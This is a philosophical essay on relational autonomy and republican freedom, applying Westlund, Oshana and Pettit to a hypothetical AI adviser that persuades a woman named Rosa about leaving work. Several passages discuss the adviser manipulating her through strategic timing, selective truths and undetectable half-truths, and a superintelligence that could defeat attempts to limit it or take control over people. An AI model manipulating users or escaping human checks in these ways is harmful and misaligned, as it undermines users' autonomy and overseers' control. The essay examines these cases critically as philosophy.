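Andrea Westlund argues that a person governs herself only if she is disposed to hold herself answerable to critical perspectives other than her own for the commitments that guide her actions. Westlund uses this condition to distinguish people who govern their commitments from people who are merely in the grip of them. In one of her examples, a woman adopts an exercise regime because she is depressed about her weight. The regime may organise her life for years, so it is in one sense her own. But a friend might well attribute her commitment to the depression, because she seems unresponsive to any objection.

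Answerability differs from the ability to argue. *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis* (Jackson, 2018) quotes a passage in which Westlund points out that someone might be able to respond to a challenge but would do so only if she gained something by it. Such a person might understand when other people owe answers and never feel that she owes one. An answerable person feels the demand to answer from within as well as from outside.

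The disposition is fairly undemanding in other ways. A person needn't have examined all her desires or win the argument, and the critics she answers can be imagined as well as real. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011), Westlund says that answerability involves humility, which means being open to the possibility that some of one's commitments will turn out to be indefensible. Too much confidence can therefore undermine autonomy, just as too little can.

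Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife fails this test. Westlund imagines a friend asking the wife why she is moving to Minneapolis for her husband's job when the move will disrupt her own life. She says it is a great opportunity for him and that he has surely thought it through. When the friend presses her, she says she just wants him to have what he wants. She hears each question as if the friend were asking her husband through her. Westlund calls this deep deference, and it undermines the wife's autonomy because every reason she has for deferring is itself deferential.

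On Westlund's account, a deferential person can be self-governing. Westlund describes two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position in their community. One is prepared to take up other people's criticisms and respond to them, even though they don't convince her, and the other is not. Westlund counts only the first as self-governing, without judging the way of life both have accepted. This gives her account an advantage over Frankfurt's test, which the Deferential Wife seems to pass because she is so wholehearted, and over any theory on which both fundamentalists are unfree because of what they believe.

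### Rosa's borrowed reasons

Rosa passes easily in variant A, where the adviser gives its reasons once, provided she would take an objection seriously. Variant C is harder because she now consults the adviser before every serious decision. Her sister might ask why she is staying in work when their father is so lonely.

Rosa might reply that the adviser recommended it, that its advice about money has been good, and that money is her main worry. She is deferring, but she has her own reasons for it and could say what would make her stop. Or she might repeat the adviser's arguments as if they were hers. That isn't wrong in itself, since people get most of their arguments from someone else. What she does when her sister objects that their father has stopped cooking for himself matters more. If Rosa sees that this bears on her decision and that she owes her sister a response, she is answerable,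 even if she can only promise to think about it. But if she asks the adviser what to say and would repeat whatever it told her, her sister is really arguing with the adviser through her.

This Rosa still differs from the Deferential Wife. Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* distinguishes deferring to a person's will from deferring to their judgment. The wife treats her husband's wanting something, whatever it is, as a weighty reason in itself. A patient who follows a doctor's orders relies on the doctor's judgment. Garnett imagines a patient who discovers that his doctor recommended medicine X to harm him, out of a grudge, while believing that Y would be best. If he still trusts her expertise, he will take Y. Rosa is presumably like the patient. If she learned that the adviser's developer wanted her in work for reasons of its own, she would want to know what the adviser really judged best for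 her.

Garnett grants that deferring to someone's judgment can also undermine autonomy, but leaves it to theories of testimony to explain when. Westlund's account suggests that it does so when the person no longer thinks she has to answer for relying on the expert.

Westlund's test handles variant B, in which the adviser spends weeks choosing what to raise and when, less well. Rosa may end up with good arguments for staying in work and a sincere willingness to discuss them. Westlund accepts that obscure outside processes can shape people's values, but thinks a person has "domesticated" those processes once she holds herself answerable for the results. By this test Rosa would govern herself, and any complaint about the adviser's methods would have to rest on something other than a loss of self-government.

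### What the persuader has to leave room for

Westlund's condition applies to Rosa, but a persuader could help her meet it or hinder her. *The Communicative Dimension of Personal Autonomy* (Pisani, 2024) draws on Jürgen Habermas's distinction between communicative and strategic action. In communicative action, speakers try to understand one another and are open to persuasion by good reasons. In strategic action, a speaker tries to influence what others do, and may hide doing so. The adviser in variant B acts strategically, even though everything it tells Rosa is true, because it treats her objections as obstacles to a conclusion it has already chosen.

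Pisani lists some ordinary norms of conversation that protect people's authority to speak for themselves, including letting the other person give her own views and allowing her a fair share of the time. People break these norms by asking a question and then answering it themselves, or by talking so long that nobody else gets a turn. An AI that can write several pages in a few seconds could easily do either, and people also seem to argue back less with an AI than with a human.

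A very good persuader could also predict Rosa's objections and address them before she spoke. Textbooks do this, often helpfully. But Pisani observes that nobody in their right mind would tell another person that they had discussed an important matter with her in their imagination and reached a conclusion. Even if the predictions were accurate, Rosa would lose the chance to say something unexpected, or to hear herself make an objection and realise how much it mattered to her.

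The adviser must let a person's reply affect what it does, as well as leave room for one. In *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, Westlund argues that a person's authority over her own choices depends partly on other people's recognition of it, and that she loses some autonomy when they fail to treat her decisions as exercises of that authority. Suppose Rosa tells the adviser she has decided to leave work, and it takes this as a sign that it should try a different approach tomorrow. The adviser is then treating her decision only as information about which arguments don't work on her.

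The adviser therefore has to be open to changing its view when Rosa gives it a good reason. It shouldn't do so whenever she objects, because an adviser that always gives way isn't responding to her reasons either.

### Someone who always loses

Suppose Rosa replies to the adviser every time, it listens, and she still loses every exchange. Westlund's test doesn't require her to win, so losing doesn't show that she has failed to answer for herself. She might also lose an argument without giving up her commitment. If she says she can't rebut the case for staying in work but wants to think about it for a while, she has responded to it.

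In *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, Lee (2022) recounts a case from the clinical ethicist Ingra Schellenberg that tests the answerability account. A patient called Betty, who had long preferred to live alone, refused a skin graft that might have saved her life. When her highly articulate doctors asked for her reasons, she seemed to think the demand itself unreasonable. Westlund concludes that Betty was in the grip of her independence and was not governing herself, because she didn't feel that she owed anyone a response. Schellenberg worries that socially vulnerable people may be especially likely to find such dialogue threatening.

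Westlund makes several allowances for people like this. Someone who feels outmatched by a more articulate critic can reflect in private, so that she isn't at the mercy of what Westlund calls "an imbalance in sheer argumentative skill". She can also respond without arguing, for example by changing or ending a relationship. She owes answers only to legitimate challenges. A challenge is legitimate only if it is clear why her reasons matter to the critic, and if they matter in a way the critic can reasonably expect her to care about.

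These allowances fit the superior persuader well. Rosa may end the conversation and think about her father on a long walk without becoming any less answerable. If she asked the adviser to criticise her plan, its challenge is legitimate because she invited it, but she would owe no answer to a shopping assistant that, unprompted, questioned her decision to leave work.

These accounts don't help against an adviser with Armstrong's any-belief power, which could have persuaded Rosa of either side. She may have the disposition Westlund describes and exercise it daily, but the adviser determines which commitments she has to answer for. Her humility even makes her easier to persuade, since a more stubborn woman would sometimes have held out.

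### Whether answering must run both ways

Rosa might have to justify herself to an adviser that never had to justify itself to her. The chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* points out that whoever holds someone answerable must be ready to listen to the answer. This requirement rules out an adviser that asks for Rosa's reasons and ignores them, but it doesn't require the adviser to give reasons for its own conduct.

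Westlund's definition doesn't require the critic to be able to answer back either, because Rosa can answer to critics she has only imagined. People also learn a great deal from books, which can't be questioned. But a book can't watch its reader and change the next page when she hesitates. If the adviser can, Rosa may need to ask why it mentioned her pension today and not yesterday before she can tell how much weight to give the point. She can remain answerable even if the adviser won't explain, but it is hard to see how it could be treating her as someone who answers for her decisions while refusing to tell her how it is trying to influence them.

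An AI could also produce a fluent justification whenever the person it advises asks for one, yet not hold itself to that justification. Westlund distinguishes being able to respond from holding oneself answerable. It is doubtful that any AI can hold itself answerable, so a requirement of mutual answerability probably has to extend to the people who built the adviser and chose its aims.

### A competence or something more

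Philosophers disagree about what Westlund has described. In a symposium on her work by Benson, Christman and colleagues (2011), Christman argues that answerability is a competence. On his view, a woman who can't respond to criticism can't sift her reasons properly. Once she learns to, she may return to exactly the values she started with, so those values were hers all along. Christman adds that if the point of answering critics is to ensure that one's commitments rest on good reasons, a cleverly programmed machine could serve that purpose by asking the right questions. Other people would then be useful for autonomy but not part of its definition.

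Westlund replies that a deeply deferential person may be quite good at examining objections and constructing arguments, but she doesn't expect herself to do so on her own behalf. If answerability is a competence, it is a normative one, because it consists in holding oneself to a demand, and a demand is something one party makes of another.

Westlund has the stronger argument about variant C. The Rosa of that variant, who carries messages between her sister and the adviser, might be an excellent debater. But Christman's machine is harder to dismiss. If imagined critics can keep Rosa answerable, an AI that questioned her closely about her plans might do so too, and it would raise objections she wouldn't think of. The danger is that she would get good at satisfying the AI without ever feeling that she owed her father or her sister an explanation.

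Benson objects that people can hold themselves answerable only if they already regard themselves as competent and worthy to answer, so Westlund's account isn't as free of values as she suggests. Westlund agrees that severe self-doubt could destroy answerability, which is presumably what happens to the physician's wife. But she is reluctant to require a separate attitude of self-worth, and Hill's example supports her. The Deferential Wife is proud of how well she serves her husband, so it is hard to say whether she has a sense of her own worth, but much easier to say that she doesn't answer for herself.

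Natalie Stoljar raised a different problem in Benson and colleagues' symposium. A disposition shows only when something triggers it, and people in oppressive conditions may never meet a serious challenge. Girls who get no education may not even develop the disposition. Westlund accepts that an answerable person whom nobody challenges is still autonomous, since she would rethink her values if she had occasion to. Most people, she notes, have some values that nobody has ever questioned. Her reply is reasonable for a few values, but it is less reassuring if Rosa talks mainly to an adviser that agrees with the views it has given her. Pisani similarly objects that answerability makes autonomy too reactive, because self-government should include starting things as well as defending them.

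Stoljar goes further in her 2018 chapter *Answerability*, arguing that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. Westlund wanted to avoid a dilemma in which harsh circumstances seem to undermine people's autonomy, yet telling them so seems to erase their agency and insult their values. Stoljar replies that denying someone's autonomy needn't do either, because a person who lacks autonomy can still be a responsible agent with her own perspective.

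This separation fits the case of the Rosa who always loses. She decides to stay in work, she can be asked to account for that decision, and she shouldn't pretend to her sister that the adviser made it. But somebody else may have controlled what she decided.

### Deference that no longer shows

James Rocha objected in the symposium that dialogical accounts are also too weak to detect deference once a person has absorbed it. His example was Clayton Bigsby, a character in a comedy sketch by Dave Chappelle. Bigsby is a blind white supremacist who doesn't know that he is black. He has written books defending his views, and Rocha thinks he could go on defending them after learning the truth, so Westlund would have to call him autonomous. Westlund answers that Bigsby is in the grip of his values, because he can't entertain the possibility that they are mistaken. This reply handles Bigsby's case,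 but not that of someone who has absorbed a low opinion of herself and discusses it with an open mind.

Lee finds the same difficulty in Westlund's example of an Anti-Feminist, who believes that wives should let their husbands decide everything. Unlike the Deferential Wife, she has arguments ready, and others can debate her. But if she argues that she should defer because the Bible requires it, she may be as deferential as the wife and just more articulate. Westlund replies that she counts as autonomous if she is willing to enter an open-ended discussion of herself and her reasons. Lee isn't satisfied, because an oppressive upbringing can distort that discussion too. For example, Benson's student, who worries about her looks, might defend the norms of beauty with complete confidence.

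Lee proposes using dialogue to judge who is autonomous, without claiming that autonomy consists in dialogue. Someone judged not to be autonomous can lose the right to make her own decisions, so making that judgement without asking her is disrespectful and careless. Lee gives the example of women who oppose abortion, some of whom describe first resisting the traditional role and then accepting it after criticising their earlier feminism. An outsider with only a theory of autonomy would not learn this, and might assume that the women had accepted sexist norms without question.

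This is a good rule for deciding how to treat people, but a persuasive AI weakens the evidence the rule relies on. Lee already warns that being articulate can hide oppressive influences. Rosa's adviser could supply her with thoughtful answers to every question her sister is likely to ask, and she would seem to an interviewer to have thought things through. The interviewer would have to ask her something the adviser hadn't prepared her for and see whether she tried to answer.

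Even that wouldn't expose fully absorbed deference. After ten years Rosa may no longer cite the adviser or feel any need to consult it, because she has come to share its sense of what counts as a good reason. She can face new objections honestly and still judge them by its standards. Westlund thinks cultures are usually complex enough to give people some basis for criticism, and this may hold for the Anti-Feminist, whose religion contains centuries of disagreement. A single adviser with a consistent outlook could give Rosa far less basis for criticism.

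Westlund can partly answer her critics. As Pisani notes, she presents answerability as necessary for autonomy and leaves open whether it is sufficient, so a person who passes her test might still lack autonomy for some other reason. But Westlund is also willing to call the Anti-Feminist autonomous on the basis of answerability, and her critics reject that conclusion. They are right that answerability can't be all there is to autonomy when someone faces a superior persuader. Autonomy may also depend on what the adviser is able to do to Rosa.

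## Accounts that test who holds power over whom

Marina Oshana thinks that a person can reason well, trust herself and answer for her commitments, and still lack autonomy because of what other people can do to her. In *Personal Autonomy in Society*, Oshana (2006) argues that someone can control her own motives but not her own life. To be autonomous, she needs actual power and authority over the choices that most affect the direction of her life, and some social relations deprive her of that control.

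Oshana's best-known example is "Taliban Woman". *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* describes her as a woman living in Afghanistan before 2001 who has embraced subservience because she believes that the Quran requires it. Subservience may also give her a sense of worth. She may not earn her own living or travel without a male relative and a man's permission. The father of her children has legal custody of them, which passes to his male relatives if he dies, and she has no say in her daughters' schooling. Any show of independence brings quick and harsh punishment. Oshana concludes that she isn't autonomous, even if she endorses all of this, because she can follow her life plan only as long as other people allow it. Westlund would count her as self-governing if she were ready to answer for her commitments.

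If Taliban Woman changes her mind at forty and decides she wants to teach, she will discover how little control she had, even the year before, when she was content.

In Oshana's reverse example, a released prisoner is rationally competent and now lives in conditions that allow autonomy, but he wants to go back to prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist perspectives explains that Oshana counts him as autonomous, because wanting other people to direct one's life is different from living under their direction. He will lose his autonomy if he returns to prison.

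She treats the Deferential Wife in the same way. The wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, whether or not she wants to be. This is less obvious than the verdict on Taliban Woman, because the husband may have no means of making his wife obey. Garnett stipulates that he lacks any legal or social capacity to coerce or obstruct her, so his only power is what she gives him by deferring. Garnett still thinks he rules her, because she treats his wishes as reasons, whatever they are. Garnett adds that she might have chosen this relationship autonomously, as the prisoner might choose prison, but she would still have chosen a life with less autonomy.

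Christman objects that Oshana's account tacitly includes an egalitarian ideal, because it seems to imply that nobody can be autonomous under an unequal political arrangement. Meyers points to rebels who thrive on resisting oppressive norms and seem autonomous. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues against making social conditions part of what autonomy is, and notes that feminists have conflicting intuitions about autonomy under oppression. The rebels show that a person can govern her own mind in terrible conditions. But a rebel who needs permission to leave the house is rebelling partly because she lacks the control Oshana describes, so her case supports Mackenzie's view that self-governance and self-determination don't always occur together. Critics also charge that Oshana's account encourages paternalism, though Humphries replies that it conflicts with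 the power relations that paternalism needs.

### Pettit's doorkeeper

Philip Pettit has developed the most detailed theory of what it is to be under someone's power. It is a theory of social freedom rather than autonomy, and he calls it republican after a tradition that began in ancient Rome. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) starts from Isaiah Berlin's picture of a free choice as a set of open doors. All the doors must be open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Otherwise a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison.

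Pettit thinks open doors aren't enough to make someone free. If a doorkeeper could shut any of them at will but leaves them open, the person goes where she likes only because the doorkeeper lets her. Pettit calls this "standby" control, and Roman republicans saw it in the position of a slave with a kindly master. An employer who may dismiss workers at will has a milder version of the same power.

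In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit defined domination by three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other party;
2. the interference would be arbitrary; and
3. it would affect some of the choices open to the other party.

Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the interfering party's decision and nothing forces that party to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Pettit later preferred the term "uncontrolled" interference, meaning interference that the person affected doesn't control. This term makes it clearer why good intentions don't prevent domination. A husband who manages his wife's money wisely still dominates her if she couldn't stop him from managing it badly.

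It also explains how people can be free under laws. A democratic state interferes with its citizens whenever it taxes them, but Pettit doesn't count this as domination if they can effectively contest decisions that don't reflect their interests or ideas. Citizens must be able to speak for themselves in public discussion, and every idea that guides the state must be open to challenge. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, sums this up as power being "hostage to reason". Those in power must give reasons that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop them if the reasons don't convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing the government.

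No protection is perfect, so Pettit needs a standard for when it is good enough. His "eyeball test" is that people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's greater power to interfere. They need security in a wide range of choices, such as speaking their minds, practising a religion and changing jobs. The test depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference, not on how they feel, so a very timid man may be secure despite his fear, while a defiant slave is not secure because he still has a master.

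People can pass the eyeball test even if they differ in wealth and influence. Pettit gives the example that only some people can speak their minds in the mass media, though he thinks there must be limits on who controls those media. So unequal power to persuade doesn't by itself mean that people fail the test.

### Undominated but not autonomous

A person can have either autonomy or freedom as non-domination without the other. A man with a crippling fear of leaving his house lacks autonomy in that part of his life, but nobody need be dominating him. In an example from Joseph Raz, a wild animal hounds a woman on a desert island, leaving her so few options that Raz thinks she can't be autonomous. She isn't dominated either, because on Pettit's theory only an agent can dominate, and there is nobody else on the island. A slave whose master leaves him alone is still dominated, but he may think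 deeply about his values and pass every test of reflection.

Oshana and Pettit both deny that a slave's contentment or his master's kindness would settle whether he is autonomous or free, and both think the master's power counts against it even if he never uses that power. For Oshana, though, domination is only one way to lose autonomy, and it has to affect things that are important to the direction of a person's life. A neighbour with uncontrolled power to decide where a woman parks would dominate her in a small way without making her less autonomous.

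### Whether a friendly AI would be a master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers took control, they might keep people as pets if people were lucky. Sparrow argues that this would be a disaster even if the owners were kind. If an AI can interfere in people's choices and they can't stop it, it dominates them, and they are unfree however well it treats them. Much research on superintelligent AI aims to make it friendly, so that it serves human interests, but a friendly AI could still have this power.

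Sparrow considers several ways an AI's friendliness might help. An AI that interferes only in people's interests is still a benevolent dictator. One that asks people what they want and does it is more promising, but Sparrow doubts that people could stop it if it no longer listened, because writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat attempts to limit its power. Even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone doesn't satisfy him, since it could still harm people if it wanted to. He thinks human freedom requires an AI that could not act against human interests, presumably because its design makes it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and if someone did, the AI's fixed idea of human interests might come to differ from people's own.

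He concludes that people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all if there is a real risk of creating a superintelligence. He also expects that people living under a friendly superintelligence would pander to it, as pets do to their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond.

Sparrow's treatment of the guarantee is probably too strict. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit makes the extent of domination depend partly on how congenial an agent finds interference. An AI that found interference deeply repugnant would then dominate people less than an indifferent one, though it might still dominate them. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that nobody could limit the AI. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales agrees that sufficiently capable and numerous AI systems in control of economies and armies would plausibly dominate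 people even if they never used their power, but he notes that some of those systems might build institutions that restrain the others.

Some philosophers would reject Sparrow's argument at an earlier step. Moen describes a "pure negative" view, associated with Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, on which a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her from doing it. On that view, an unused power does not make anyone unfree, though it may be a good reason to worry about the future. The usual counterexample is a slave whose kindly master lets him do everything a free man can do. It seems odd to say that this slave lacks only security.

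### Luck's benevolent God

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in the place of the AI. Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne infers that God is perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in human choices whenever it seemed right, and nobody could remove God from power or meet God as an equal. If Sparrow's reasoning is sound, people who value freedom should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects anyone who wants God to exist to find this hard to accept.

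Luck avoids the conclusion by denying that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines two futures. In the first, a friendly AI gives humanity technologies that lead to extreme decadence, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. The AI can't act against human interests, so they destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second AI is better, although it dominates people. He calls the right amount of freedom "optimal" freedom, which is as much as people can have alongside a dominator that interferes only when it is right to.

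Luck uses parenting to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't give children adequate care and intimacy without having some power to dominate them, and that parents should dominate as little as they can. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children in this respect, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator.

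Luck's reply is about whether domination is always bad. He accepts that a friendly AI would dominate people and reduce their freedom, so he gives no reason to think that those people would be autonomous on Oshana's account. He might be right that autonomy is sometimes worth giving up, but that would justify a powerful AI without showing that it leaves people's autonomy intact.

The story about the aliens shows that people should want something able to stop them from committing atrocities, but not that this restraint has to be beyond their control. A constitutional court can stop a majority from persecuting a minority even though citizens can change the constitution or have a say in who appoints the judges. Luck could answer that corrupted citizens would use that control to abolish the court. They might, but a restraint that nobody can remove is safe only if its judgment stays good for ever.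 Swinburne's God has good judgment by definition, whereas an AI has it only if its developers succeeded in giving it. Even if a power to prevent atrocities were justified, that wouldn't justify a power to decide whether a woman leaves work to look after her father.

### Is persuasion a capacity to interfere?

Sparrow's superintelligence could presumably use force, but Rosa's adviser only talks to her. She can close the conversation, ask her sister or ignore what it tells her, so it isn't obvious that Pettit's definition applies to an adviser like this.

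Pettit's 2024 chapter names three ways to hinder a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a worse one by attaching a penalty, and misrepresenting it. Misrepresentation includes lying and manipulating how a person perceives or understands the option. Offering a person a reward she may refuse doesn't hinder her, because she keeps all her original options. A good argument is more like such a reward than a penalty. If the adviser gives Rosa an accurate account of her pension, leaving work remains as available to her as before. On this definition, honest persuasion isn't interference, so even a great talent for it isn't a capacity to interfere.

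However, a vastly superior persuader would also be good at dishonest persuasion. An adviser that can predict which truths will move Rosa can probably also predict which half-truths will, and which omissions she won't notice. Pettit counts a capacity to interfere even when it is unused, so the adviser's honesty doesn't settle the question. If it could make caring for her father look like financial ruin whenever it chose, without her being able to tell, it has that capacity even if it always tells her the truth.

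Bales's account covers persuasion more directly because it starts from a broader notion of power. One party has power over another to the extent that it can get her to do things she wouldn't otherwise do, including by shaping her beliefs and preferences. But power over someone needn't disempower her. Bales borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the players' training and positions with their consent and for their benefit. He reserves "domination" for illegitimate power, which plausibly includes power that its holder could use without regard to the interests of those under it. On this account, the adviser plainly has power over Rosa, and the question is whether anything makes it use that power in her interests.

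Rosa's ability to walk away is part of the answer. Pettit now defines domination in a single choice in terms of interference that an agent can carry out with little or no difficulty or danger, and Rosa's alternatives can make misleading her both difficult and dangerous. Suppose the adviser would need ten misleading statements to persuade her. She checks one statement in five at random with an independent source, which exposes a misleading one nine times out of ten. Each misleading statement then has an 18% chance of being exposed. A single one would have an 82% chance of going undetected, but the chance that all ten would go undetected is only about 14% (0.82¹⁰). If the adviser would lose her trust once exposed, checking even one statement in five gives it a strong reason not to mislead her.

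The protection is much weaker if the adviser can predict which statements she will check, or can mislead her by choosing among true statements, as the politician did with his two audiences. She also needs a reason to leave, but she won't get one from skilful misrepresentation, and an adviser that could convince her of anything could convince her to stay. If her employer and her bank use the same adviser, she may have nowhere else to go.

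So whether a superior persuader dominates people depends on more than its skill. A chatbot that argues better than its users dominates them only slightly, if at all, when they can check its claims and easily stop using it. An adviser with the power Armstrong describes, to make people believe anything, would dominate them even if it used no force and left them free to leave, because it would also control whether they chose to leave.

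### Why silence leaves the power in place

These accounts support the abstention argument more than the relational accounts based on reflection or answerability do. The argument's status version, in which the gap in power is itself the problem, is correct if Oshana is right about autonomy and the adviser can settle the important matters of Rosa's life. Pointing out that autonomy is relational isn't enough to reject this version, because the problem is Rosa's relation to the adviser.

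But the status version doesn't support abstention, because a silent adviser is like the doorkeeper who leaves the doors open. Rosa makes up her own mind only because the adviser lets her, and it could change its policy tomorrow. Abstention might prevent particular acts of manipulation, which is worth something, but it doesn't reduce the adviser's power over her. Sparrow's proposal to reconsider building such systems at all would address that power, though it would mean giving up everything else they might do.

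If a regulator would detect and stop any attempt to persuade Rosa, the adviser has less power over her than if it had merely decided to keep quiet. But the reduction comes from the enforcement, and enforcing a less drastic rule could also reduce the adviser's power. For instance, a regulator might let the adviser argue with her if it disclosed its aim, and stop it otherwise.

Whoever can check an AI adviser also gains power. *Preserving Republican Freedom*, by Lovett and Pettit, answers a related objection from Thomas Simpson. He argues that republican freedom is impossible because people need a state they control together to protect them from one another, but if they can control it together, they dominate each individual. A large public acting through elections and courts can't interfere with one person as easily as a master can. A regulator of AI advisers raises a smaller version of the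 same problem, which is less serious if no single person can use the regulator's power at will and the people it affects can challenge what it does.

Persuasive power is unusually hard to check, though, because the check depends on persuasion. Citizens restrain a government when they find its reasons unconvincing. A tyrant with an army can ignore their objections, but they still know they object. A vastly superior persuader could convince them that its power was justified, and they might then vote to extend it after a free discussion. Pettit's eyeball test would still apply, because it depends on whether they have good reason to be afraid, not on whether they feel afraid. But the persuader could also influence their judgment of whether they had such a reason.

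### Rosa, her adviser and the company behind it

In variant A, where the adviser gives its reasons once, Oshana would look first at Rosa's circumstances. Rosa is autonomous if she can really choose between working and caring for her father, which depends on her savings, her employer and the help available to him. An employer who can refuse her shorter hours and dismiss her at will may threaten her autonomy more than the adviser does. By Pettit's test, however, the adviser dominated her in variant A if it could easily have misled her, even though it only offered good reasons.

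For the same reason, the weeks of careful timing in variant B don't by themselves change Pettit's verdict. The adviser has the same power in both variants but uses some of it only in B. If Rosa could have checked its claims, found out what it was doing and stopped it, the adviser may have treated her badly without being her master. If it could have brought her to either conclusion whatever she did, she kept the authority to decide but lost the power, and Oshana requires both, at least for a decision this important.

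In variant C, Rosa's habit of consulting the adviser can itself give it power over her. Someone who always asks her accountant about tax still runs the rest of her life. But if Rosa does what the adviser recommends about her job, her father, her money and her friends, she resembles the Deferential Wife, and on Oshana's account it doesn't matter that she is happy with the arrangement. Garnett's distinction between deferring to someone's will and trusting their judgment counts in her favour, provided that she would stop if the advice turned bad. Pettit would ask how hard it would be for her to stop. Years of dependence may have made it so hard to leave that the adviser could now interfere safely, even if it couldn't when she first used it. If she has also let it run her bank account and answer her letters, it can remove her options as well as misrepresent them.

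In all three variants, the power may belong to the company that runs the adviser rather than to the adviser itself. Only an agent can dominate, and Pettit counts corporate bodies as agents. The company can retrain the adviser or change its instructions, and so change what it recommends to Rosa and every other user without asking any of them. If the AI reliably does what the company wants, the company is the doorkeeper. The AI itself would hold the power only if it could pursue its own aims and the company couldn't stop it. Bales also notes that a group of people might use AI systems to seize power over everyone else, even if the systems had no aims of their own.

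Better control of the AI by its developer therefore doesn't necessarily help Rosa, just as a slave is no freer when the overseer obeys the master. Sparrow observes that some organisations funding work on friendly AI get money from people and companies that already hold vast power over the users of their products. He suspects this is why researchers worry much more about whether AI will be friendly than about the power it would have. His guess about motives may be unfair, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The existing power is real, and a company with a vastly superior persuader would have much more of it.

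It is at least easier to say how people might check a company. Courts can fine it, legislators can regulate it and customers can leave, although its own product might be advising all three. Even if the company promises that its adviser will never try to persuade anybody, Rosa still depends on the company's goodwill unless someone outside the company can detect a breach and stop it.

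## Whether lost autonomy would permit paternalism

If other people's power can take away Rosa's autonomy, it may also take away her best defence against those who want to run her life for her. Paternalism is acting against a person's will, or without regard to it, for her own good. The usual objection is that she is autonomous, so the decision is hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on autonomy calls being autonomous "a barrier to unchecked paternalism". Accounts like Oshana's seem to lower this barrier for the people who already have the least control over their lives:

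1. Only a person's autonomy protects her decisions from interference for her own good.
2. Some social conditions remove a person's autonomy, however well she reasons.
3. Therefore people who live under those conditions lack this protection.

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to accept that paternalism is permissible toward people whose social conditions have removed their autonomy. Critics of constitutively relational accounts avoid this conclusion by denying that social conditions can remove autonomy by themselves. Defenders of those accounts mostly deny that autonomy is the only protection against paternalism.

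### Adaptive preferences and the agency dilemma

Many of the disputed cases involve adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. In Jon Elster's standard example, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist perspectives gives Martha Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also believed that women have to put up with it.

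People often know more about their own situation than some philosophers suggest when they treat all such preferences as lacking autonomy. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of women in India who live in seclusion at home and veil in public. They acknowledge that seclusion limits their education and makes them depend on men, but they also value the standing that veiling gives them among other Muslim women. It is not obvious that women who can set out these costs and benefits have been fooled.

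Khader calls the resulting problem the "agency dilemma". In a passage quoted in *Socially Embedded Agency*, she says feminists face a "balancing act". Stressing what people manage to choose under oppression may make the oppression look harmless, while stressing the damage it does may imply that its victims can't act for themselves.

Invented examples can make the balance harder to strike. In *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, Herr objects that Oshana's Taliban Woman, who embraces her subservience, is largely imaginary. Herr cites Elaheh Rostami-Povey's claim that most Afghan women resisted the Taliban, openly or subtly, and that the few who shared its ideology gained status by enforcing it on other women. This is a reason to ask women about their lives before deciding whether they are autonomous, though it doesn't refute Oshana.

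### Holroyd's general objection

Holroyd (2009) argues in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions* that no constitutively relational account, whatever social relations it requires, can identify the people who ought to be protected from hard paternalism. Hard paternalism forces a person's choice or attaches a heavy burden to it, rather than only advising or warning them. Holroyd thinks we have good reasons to keep using autonomy to determine who has this protection, and therefore rejects constitutively relational accounts.

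In one of Oshana's own examples, two women come to endorse life as submissive housewives through the same psychological processes, but only one lives in a society that would let her leave that life. Oshana's account lets us call her the more autonomous of the two. If autonomy is what protects decisions, officials would need a better reason to overrule her than to overrule the woman who can't leave. This seems backwards, because the woman who can't leave has the same understanding of her life and fewer ways to resist interference.

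The objection applies even if the required relations are morally uncontroversial. If autonomy required only a weekly conversation with another person, a sensible hermit would lack it, and officials could apparently force him to return to town for his own good.

Westlund's account in *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009) is constitutively relational, but it may escape Khader's objections because even a hermit can hold himself answerable to critics. Khader therefore classes it with accounts that base autonomy on a person's internal psychology. She adds that her objections would apply if it required people to answer to actual critics.

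### Christman's perfectionism charge

Christman's objection is narrower than Holroyd's because it applies only to accounts that build values into the relations they require. He thinks Oshana's account leads to political perfectionism, the view that the state should promote sound ideals of how to live even if reasonable citizens reject them. As Martin reports, he calls it "dangerous" to make egalitarian relationships part of the definition of autonomy, since a life of deference then can't count as autonomous.

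Natalie Stoljar replies that "perfectionism" can mean that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, that individuals ought to promote those goods, or that the state ought to. Oshana's account implies at most the first of these. Christman presumably accepts it too, because he thinks autonomy is valuable even for people who don't care about it. What the state may do about such goods is a further question. Stoljar also argues that Christman's own test is not neutral. It discounts reflection that a lack of education has distorted, so it seems to require schooling for girls even in communities that object to it.

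She also denies that perfectionist policies must be disrespectful. In her view, respect depends on how people reach a decision, not on whether they stay neutral about the answer. A court can respect the party that loses, and a committee can respect a member it outvotes if it lets her explain her reasons and respond to the other side.

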